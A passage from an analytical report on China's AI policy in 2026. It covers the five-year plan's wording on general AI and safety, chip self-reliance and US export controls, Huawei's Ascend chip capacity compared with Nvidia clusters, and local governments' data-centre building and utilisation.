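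The verb "explore" may matter more than the translation. The plan attaches no date, budget or required result to it, so a developer that never built AGI would not breach the plan. But the phrase also gives official approval to those who want to try, without setting any condition that they must meet first. Nothing in this sentence would stop Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, who has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI.

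### Safety and jobs

The plan's main safety passage is in the chapter on regulation. It promises to manage AI risk over the "full lifecycle" of a system and to strengthen security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for better algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments, and clearer liability for developers, operators and users (EUCLERA).

Concordia AI considers this a real advance on the previous plan, which had only a brief reference to AI safety technology. It traces the wording to Xi's remarks at the Politburo's AI study session in April 2025. But the only dangers the drafters named here were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia AI fairly finds general language sensible in a document that must last five years, but this language leaves it unclear whether monitoring covers a model in training or only a product on the market.

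"Full lifecycle" is the broadest term, since a model's life begins with its training. A regulator could cite it to demand tests before or during a training run. The other terms apply to AI systems that already exist. Monitoring finds a problem, a warning alerts people to it, and an emergency response limits the damage. The text does not describe a level of danger at which training should stop.

Elsewhere, the plan proposes intervening later, through "trigger-based regulation" of emerging industries, including robotics and other "embodied" AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She says China has taken a similarly permissive approach to generative AI. Waiting for concrete risks is less suited to loss of control than to harms that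 are visible early and repairable, if the first clear sign of lost control might come too late.

The five-year plan is more specific about jobs. Under it, the government aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, survey AI's effects on employment, and help people keep their jobs or retrain for new ones. The State Council had already asked for AI to fill dangerous or hard-to-staff posts, and for innovation funding to favour fields that create jobs. According to Concordia AI, the government is also preparing a separate policy on AI and employment.

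This worry could slow AI, most likely by slowing its adoption. The immediate threat to jobs comes from cheap existing models that replace clerks, not from more powerful models still in the laboratory. If unemployment rose, the government could delay the use of agents in offices without restricting frontier training.

### Is the tone restrained?

Readers of the plan have drawn different conclusions. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Caixin columnist Chen Changhua (2026) finds its tone "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese models. According to Caixin's digest of his article, jobs are a main reason, because 42% of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and AI could automate much of the work they are training for. The digest adds that state funding favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research, so AI companies have to look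 for revenue.

Arcesati, writing before the legislature adopted the plan, expected an "all-in embrace" of AI and said the leadership treats it as a cure for problems from ageing to climate change. She doubts the returns will justify the hype and would rather measure output per worker than the number of robots. Trivium China mainly sees urgency, especially in the call for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology. It reads the cautious wording on AGI as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that making current models larger is the only way forward.

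Concordia AI takes a position in between. In its view, the new plan shifts from the previous plan's treatment of AI as a field of frontier research to treating it as a tool for raising productivity, but changes little from the policies of 2024 and 2025.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen is struck by how little the drafters said about frontier models and Arcesati by how much Beijing expects from applications. Counting mentions of AI does not settle the matter, because the counts vary with the method. For the new plan, Concordia AI finds 30 mentions and Chorzempa finds 52. For the previous plan, The Star finds 11 and Chorzempa finds six.

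Chen attributes the quiet tone to jobs and money, and Trivium attributes it to doubt about the technical route. Neither cites fear that a frontier model might escape control. This restraint could therefore disappear if the job market improved or larger models proved worthwhile.

### Adoption and frontier training

The documents are far more exact about adoption than about frontier training.

| Text | On adoption | On frontier training |
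|---|---|---|
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Stronger models, more efficient training, very large clusters |
| AI + Manufacturing opinions, January 2026 | 1,000 agents, 500 typical uses and 1,000 benchmark firms by 2027 | Better training chips, research on new kinds of AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI+ across the economy, but no penetration indicator | Faster breakthroughs in core technology, studies for very large clusters, exploration of general AI |
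| Government Work Report, March 2026 | Faster use of devices and agents, large-scale commercial use | Huge computing clusters |

The entries in the right-hand column include no numbers for the size of a training run, the date of a model or the score it should reach, and firms could meet the numbers in the middle column with existing models. A slowdown alone would therefore not make officials miss a numerical AI target.

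Halting development of a model because it is too dangerous would go against the direction of both documents. The State Council's AI+ initiative calls for continual improvement in models' capabilities, and the five-year plan calls for faster breakthroughs in core AI technologies. The passages on AI in these documents neither limit capability nor assign an agency to decide when a model has become too dangerous to develop further. An official who supports a new training run can quote the documents directly, while one who wants to halt it can cite only general phrases such as "full lifecycle" risk management.

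Some of the broader goals also depend on what other countries do. The eight agencies' manufacturing opinions call for the scale and capabilities of China's AI industry to rank among the highest in the world by 2027 (CSET), and the five-year plan calls for China to lead or share the lead in more fields of technology. China could fall short of these goals if it alone slowed its frontier development, but its rank might not change if the other leading countries slowed at the same time.

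## Does chip self-reliance speed up or slow down Chinese AI?

Compute is the main practical limit on frontier development in China, and the best AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose sales to China depend on Washington. Beijing wants to replace them with Chinese chips. In the short run this policy slows frontier training, because Chinese developers go without faster chips they could have bought. If the policy succeeds, it will later speed up training, because foreign governments could no longer hold back Chinese AI by withholding chips.

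### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a design, a layout of billions of transistors, and China is strong at this stage. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and smaller firms such as Cambricon and Biren design competing chips. But most chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and in mid-2025 the US government stopped these companies from selling it to China for about five weeks.

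A factory then makes the chip on a silicon wafer. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, the most advanced contract chipmaker. American rules have cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020, so Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese company. SMIC makes the Ascend 910C with a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. But in 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC in an Ascend processor.

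SMIC lags mostly because of lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines that use 193-nanometre light and exposes the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can add defects, so SMIC gets fewer good chips per wafer.

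The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Huawei has begun to use its own memory, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists this among the company's ways of narrowing the gap with Nvidia. Trivium China thinks the state has limited ability to speed up this work, and that officials will have to wait for SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to make progress.

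The last dependence is on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must adapt their code before it runs well on an Ascend chip. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has more than 5,200 active developers a month, 61% of them from outside Huawei, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on Huawei's annual conference by the Chinese business site 财经网. Nvidia reports millions of CUDA developers, but it counts them differently.

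### American export controls since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the purpose was to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. Washington barred the first of these in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024.

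Policy has been less steady since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

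Few chips arrived, because by then Beijing was the one refusing them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive said shipments had stopped, and she gave no reason (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

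Two days later, a new American rule also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Companies had been renting these chips, and the earlier controls on shipments did not clearly prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the export control bureau in the US Commerce Department, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

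The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, or roughly 15,800 units. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold, whereas a frontier training cluster may have 100,000 chips. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

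At the start of December 2026, Nvidia could not sell its newest chips to China. It could get licences for the H200 but was not shipping it, and it could sell less powerful products freely.

### What Beijing has published, and what it has not

The five-year plan gives chips a prominent place but sets no target for them. It calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo interprets the plan as aiming more to build up everything around the chips, from software to data, than to reach a particular level of performance or output.

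The plan also leaves its "extraordinary measures" undefined. Trivium China found a clue in an article published alongside the plan in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School. The article pointed out that the United States and Europe also use huge subsidies and localisation requirements. The government's work report made semiconductors a "pillar industry", and Trivium expects this to bring more subsidies, cheap credit and government orders. But Trivium found no explicit call in the March documents to replace foreign chips wholesale or to create a large new subsidy programme.

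In May 2024, the finance ministry, state banks and other investors set up the third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two funds combined. The state has also turned the 20% price advantage for domestic goods in government purchasing into a rule, which took effect in January 2026. Eligibility depends on where a product is made, so goods from a foreign company's factory in China can qualify, but a chip made in Taiwan cannot.

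The measures aimed most directly at Nvidia are known mainly from press reports. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator, the CAC, had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, each purchase of H200s now needs approval from the NDRC, the planning agency.

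Reuters also reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers that at least half of the equipment in new factories had to be Chinese. It reported that the government wanted a Chinese EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028. A prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not yet made a chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

| Goal or measure | Content | How it is known |
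|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan (2026) | "Decisive breakthroughs" in chips, no number | Published |
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Published |
| Government purchasing (2026) | 20% price advantage for goods made in China | Published |
| State-funded data centres | Only Chinese AI chips in new projects | Press reports |
| New chip factories | At least half of equipment Chinese | Press reports |
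| EUV lithography | Working chips by 2028 | Press reports |
| H200 imports | Case-by-case approval, in limited numbers | Press reports |

Officials can tighten or relax unpublished measures without admitting to a change of policy, and companies can't easily challenge them. Such measures are also harder to interpret, since the reports about them rest on anonymous sources and the government rarely explains itself. It gave one public explanation in July 2025, when the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied the flaws existed. The CAC's concern was *anquan* in the sense of protection from foreign interference. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also lists supply cut-offs as a risk.

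### What Huawei and its competitors can supply

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips fell from 95% to zero, its chief executive said in October 2025, and Chinese companies took over part of the demand. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, ordered 200,000 chips from Cambricon that year, helping Cambricon make its first profit, according to a digest of Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren's revenue rose almost twentyfold in the first half of 2026, to $184 million, and cites a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60% of the market by the end of the year.

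Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said a year later that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company admits that good market data are hard to find (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Huawei also admits that it cannot keep up with demand (Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026)), so supply is a more pressing problem than demand.

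Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them into what it calls a supernode or SuperPoD, a group of chips with such fast connections that they work like one computer. By September 2026 it had installed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the 910C, according to 财经网, and had begun to sell the successor, the Ascend 950, at scale. 董 and 白 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, that the next version holds up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, compared with 1,024 chips in the previous generation.

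The first 960 chip is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Huawei (2026) puts the full SuperPoD's speed at 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Nvidia lists about the same speed for its H200, which went on sale in 2024. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed again with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

These chips are much further along for running models than for training them. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, and said the system already handled substantial traffic from real users. Responses were fast for users in a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about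 138 tokens a second.

The figures are less useful for judging the chip itself. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), 97.2% of the input tokens came from a cache, meaning the system reused results from text it had already processed. Each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second at full load. DeepSeek's figure of 930,000 is much higher because it includes the cached tokens. DeepSeek gave no comparison with Nvidia, and the published code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

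The statement does not cover training, which is harder on the hardware because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly and one failure can halt the whole run. Huawei says that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips, and that no other Chinese platform supports this kind of training (黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*). The count does not separate frontier models from small ones.

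### Matching an Nvidia cluster

Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that 100,000 chips had become the standard for training the largest models. To see the size of the gap, suppose an American company has 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a Chinese company wants to match it with the 910C.

The number of Chinese chips needed depends on how they compare with Nvidia's in peak speed and in the share of that peak their clusters achieve in training. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that an Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips performs 180 petaflops (180 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on 16-bit numbers and draws 145 kilowatts. It estimated 300 petaflops and 559 kilowatts for a Huawei supernode with 384 Ascend 910C chips. That is 2.5 petaflops for each Nvidia chip and 0.78 for each Huawei chip, so on peak speed alone the Chinese company needs 3.2 times as many chips,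 or 320,000 to match 100,000 of Nvidia's.

This assumes that both clusters use their chips equally well. Huawei says communication takes up more than 40% of training time in ordinary clusters of 100,000 chips. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports a Huawei executive's claim that the company's new connections raise utilisation, the share of peak speed that training achieves, from 20% to 35%. Huawei also cites a simulated improvement of 2.75 times, which does not match those percentages. If the Nvidia cluster ran at 35% and the Chinese one at 20%, the Chinese company would need 1.75 times as many chips as it would if utilisation were equal.

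| Cluster | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 100,000 | about 200 MW |
| Ascend 910C, same utilisation | 320,000 | about 470 MW |
| Ascend 910C at 20%, Nvidia at 35% | 560,000 | about 820 MW |

China can supply the extra power. The additional 270 megawatts in the second row is about 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.02% of the country's electricity consumption, and some local governments subsidise the bill.

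Getting the chips is harder, because each 910C contains two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, and China's chip industry is short of both. Making 320,000 of them requires 640,000 good dies and about 2.6 million stacks. All the 910C supernodes that Huawei had installed by September would together match about 120,000 GB200s, assuming there were 1,000 supernodes with 384 chips each. They belong to many different customers, so no developer could use them all for one training run.

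Newer Chinese chips only partly close the gap with Nvidia's. Matching the 8-bit computing power of 100,000 Nvidia GB200s would take around 256,000 Ascend 960s, based on the figure of about 5 petaflops per GB200 that Nvidia's specifications imply. Nvidia has been selling the GB200 since late 2024 and has faster chips on the way to American customers.

### The price of refusing foreign chips

Beijing could reduce the shortage by letting more Nvidia chips in. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while the government withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). At peak speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would provide about 590 exaflops, roughly twice the 300 or so provided by all 1,000 of the 910C supernodes that Huawei had installed. China also has other Chinese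 chips and older Nvidia ones.

Chinese companies can't easily use Nvidia's H200 chips where they are. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing wants most of each company's allowance to stay off the mainland and has directed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, 600,000 H200s would draw up to 765 megawatts.

DeepSeek's experience is also direct evidence of a delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The attempt ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. It also missed its planned release in May. Shan and Patel (2026) still say in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs.

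Beijing has accepted this slowdown for the sake of independence, not safety, and the clearest sign is the exceptions it makes. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. A government that wanted to slow frontier development for safety reasons would restrict the chips used for training and worry less about those that run finished models.

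The same division of labour reduces the slowdown in frontier development. Every Ascend chip used to answer users' questions frees an Nvidia chip for training, and Chinese brokers expect this arrangement to spread, according to 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). Scarcity also pushes developers to train more efficiently. Neither effect makes up for hundreds of thousands of missing chips, but development slows less than the hardware figures alone suggest.

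In return, Beijing gets protection from decisions made in Washington. A Chinese developer that built its plans around the H20 would have lost its supply in April 2025, and one that rented chips in Malaysia may lose access to them in February 2027. Orders for Ascend chips also pay for the next generation and give engineers a reason to improve the software. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

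If they are right, American controls will become a weaker limit on Chinese frontier development. The controls restrict how much compute Chinese developers can train with, although they are not a safety measure. Once Chinese factories can supply enough good chips, only China could impose such a limit. That may be years away, since SMIC still lacks EUV machines and Nvidia keeps improving its chips. A policy that slows China in 2026 could therefore leave it freer to accelerate around 2030.

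### Bargaining and loose enforcement

This account takes Beijing's restrictions at face value, but they could also be a bargaining position. Washington first offered the H20 and then the better H200, so Beijing may hope that refusing the H200 will bring an offer of Blackwell chips or some other concession in trade talks. Case-by-case approval suits this purpose, because officials can let in a few thousand chips as a sign of goodwill and then stop again. In August 2026 they let ByteDance and Tencent have about 10,000 each.

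Bargaining may explain the timing of some decisions, but it doesn't explain the whole policy well. A government that only wanted better terms would have little reason to put 344 billion yuan into a chip fund or make factories buy Chinese equipment. Bargaining and self-reliance can also coexist as motives, since a country with good chips of its own can bargain harder for foreign ones.

Despite the restrictions, chips have entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, Reuters' sources said, and dealers offer servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington bans outright, for more than 20 million yuan. A university's purchasing record from October lists two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules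 allow, worth over 35 billion dollars at list price. These orders suggest that the companies do not expect to give up Nvidia soon.

The US government has been inconsistent too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, the same month his bureau tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

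Still, the restrictions have some effect. By late October, a dealer on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Growing demand explains part of the increase, but a buyer who could import freely from Hong Kong would have little reason to pay that much. Large companies can get around the restrictions with the weaker cards, their own allowances and data centres abroad. A smaller developer has fewer ways to train a frontier model, and probably bears more of the burden of self-reliance.

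## Why do local governments race to build AI capacity, and can Beijing restrain them?

Chinese frontier developers cannot get enough good chips, yet many of the country's data centres are half empty. Local governments helped build a large share of them, for reasons that have little to do with frontier development. Beijing has criticised the waste since 2025 and tightened some rules, but it is also planning a much larger build-out.

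### How much compute China has

Chinese officials track "intelligent computing capacity", the combined peak speed of the AI chips in the country's data centres. It stood at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, 2.5 times the level a year earlier, according to an NDRC spokesperson quoted in Cailian Press's *国家发改委回应大规模投建算力网* (2026). By the end of June it had reached 2,185 exaflops, according to People's Daily Online's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026).

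In August 2026 the government set a target of 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030. China could reach it by the end of 2030 with growth of about 40% a year. That is slower than the recent pace, as capacity grew by 16% in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Comparisons with older figures are misleading because the unit has changed. Hanso (2025) points out in *More Than Meets the AI* that the government's goal of 300 exaflops for 2025 referred to calculations on 32-bit numbers. The newer figures refer to 16-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. The change of unit therefore explains part of the apparent jump from the 268 exaflops that The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives for 2024.

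Analysts usually convert such figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 2,185 exaflops is worth about 2.2 million of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much compute Chinese users and developers need. Its minimum is 558,000 H100-equivalents, including about 128,000 for training, and the estimate rises to 2.8 million if only a fifth of the fleet is busy at any time. The official figure is near the top of this range, so it is plausible as a count of installed chips, but it does not measure how many are in use.

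### Hubs, money and power

The national data-centre programme is called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". In 2022, about 80% of China's compute was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, so the NDRC wanted to move computing inland. It designated eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan*, the government had put 44 billion yuan into the programme by August 2024, and total investment had passed 200 billion.

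The name exaggerates how far west the computing has gone. Only four of the eight hubs (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) are remote, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The other four are around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta cities, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The three provinces with the most capacity, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, are all on the coast.

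Irene and Nick also dispute the economic case for the programme. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but operating costs are small compared with the price of the chips and buildings. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity accounts for only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI site over three years.

China has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) say in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that the country's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Data centres use only 1.68% of China's electricity and may use 3% by 2030, according to The Strategist. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the state grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous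 five years, and that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year.

Even so, Everlyn and colleagues estimate the capacity of China's data centres at just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. They counted more than 1,000 buildings one by one because published estimates of the Chinese total differed by a factor of 15. Another 20 gigawatts have a scheduled completion date, and companies and officials have announced 30 more with no date set.

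Private companies pay for much of the recent growth. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they earned. ByteDance rents about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. But the state's telecoms companies own about a third.

Beijing may be preparing to spend far more. In June 2026, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres, mostly with Chinese chips. Asked about such investment on 18 June, the NDRC's spokesperson gave no sum. She said that market forces would play the decisive role and that she expected capacity to keep growing fast.

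### Huawei's largest known site

National totals are a poor measure of capacity for frontier training, which needs many chips in one place. The research group Epoch AI therefore examined a single Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Its paper *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

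Nobody outside Huawei can count the chips, so Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which the building must remove. They identified the cooling units on each roof, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to infer the power available to the servers. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades, and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, suggested that three of the four were running.

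They then used Huawei's estimated sales, assuming chips enter use four months after sale, to estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

Cottier and Bye's 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if their figure for the American site is right. The estimate also depends on how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes they are 76% full, the reported average for the surrounding development zone, but a flagship site could be fuller.

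Horinger is also only one site. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for comparable sites and found two, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, that may match or slightly exceed it. They could have missed a larger one, and their estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But an error big enough to close a fourteenfold gap is unlikely. By the conversion used above, Colossus 2 alone has about half as much computing power as the Chinese government reports for the whole country.

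The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a new building opens. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on the largest data centres. If that pace continued, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

### Why local officials build

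Local officials who want promotion need results that their superiors can see, and a data centre provides several. In 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), 刘溪禾 writes that local governments judge these projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the petaflops installed. Companies look instead at how many hours the chips work and what each answer costs. The officials who attracted a centre can therefore count it as a success on the day it opens, even if it has no customers yet.

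Officials also want a replacement for the property market. For two decades local governments sold land to developers to pay for services and more construction, until the market collapsed. The economist Sheng Songcheng and his co-authors argue that many local governments now mistakenly expect data centres to fill the gap (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026, *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*). A centre with a thousand chips needs only a few dozen staff, and its equipment loses most of its value within a few years.

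Local governments also build AI capacity partly because it is fashionable. The party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from the field (Fu, 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Jamestown Foundation).

Local governments compete for projects by offering cheap land and electricity, lower rents, tax breaks and housing for staff. They also invest directly, often through guidance funds, which put public money into companies to attract private investors. The Strategist says that data centres using Chinese chips have been able to recover up to half of their electricity costs since November 2025.

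Compute vouchers subsidise the customers. If a city's vouchers covered 30% of the cost, for example, a start-up renting a million yuan of computing would pay 700,000 and the city would pay the rest. Sheng and colleagues put annual spending on vouchers and construction subsidies at 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million in Shenzhen and 50 million in Hubei province. Rich cities can offer more, so vouchers tend to draw customers away from the poorer regions that the national programme was meant to help.

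These sums are small compared with the cost of building data centres. Local governments and their financing companies, which together account for about 35% of the investors in data centres, borrow to cover that cost. In December 2024, Beijing made borrowing easier by letting provinces use special bonds, which a project is supposed to repay from its own income, as the starting capital for computing equipment. It also raised the share of these bonds that a province may use as capital from 25% to 30%.

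Even counties and towns have joined in. Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan data centre, according to Frank Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Local officials say Jiashan's centre is designed to train the next generation of AI models. Its full capacity will be 30 exaflops, equal to about 30,000 H100 chips and less than 3% of Colossus 2. It could train small or specialised models but would be of little use for training frontier models.

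### Ulanqab and its imitators

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is the strongest example in favour of the strategy. It has cold weather and cheap electricity, it is close enough to Beijing for fast connections, and its government strongly backed data centres. Huxiu (虎嗅) links Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Apple, among other companies, to Ulanqab and two other inland cities.

In 2025, Ulanqab had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres in operation. By June 2026, it had 12.5 gigawatts in operation or planned. The second figure includes data centres that have not been built, although 虎嗅 presents the change as a tenfold expansion. The 12.5 gigawatts equals about half of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues found in China, or about a sixth if their total includes scheduled and announced projects. Some of the planned centres will probably never be built. But demand already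 exists, and one of the two sites that may rival Horinger is in Ulanqab.

Other inland governments built similar data centres without the same advantage of location. Guizhou, a poor south-western province and one of the eight hubs, has heavy debts and has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies, according to The Strategist. Shaanxi was not a hub but built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one.

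An unnamed inland city put a computing centre of about a thousand chips more than 20 kilometres outside town, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported. Servers filled less than half of its racks, and those servers ran at less than 30% of capacity. Running the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), a commentary on the risk of a computing bubble, puts the break-even point for small western centres at about 70% use. If income is proportional to use, a centre at 30% earns three-sevenths of its costs, so this one would lose about 17 million yuan a year.

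### How much capacity is idle?

Estimates of use across the country vary from 30% to more than 70%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source of figure | Use | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Official, June 2026 | 71.4% | Use of computing facilities |
| Chinese state institute CAICT, 2025 | 36.8% | Hours that AI chips worked, as a share of hours available |
| Inspur's research institute | about 30% | Average use in AI computing centres |
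| Tencent Cloud, 2026 | under 30% | Useful output as a share of the chips' peak speed |

The lowest utilization figures exaggerate the waste. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud got 30% by multiplying the share of time that chips are in use, about 50% on average, by the share of their peak speed that they reach when in use, about 60%. 科技四少 concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing are wasted. But no chip reaches its peak speed in practice, and even a busy training cluster may reach only a third of it. By Zhang's numbers, only about half of the capacity is idle.

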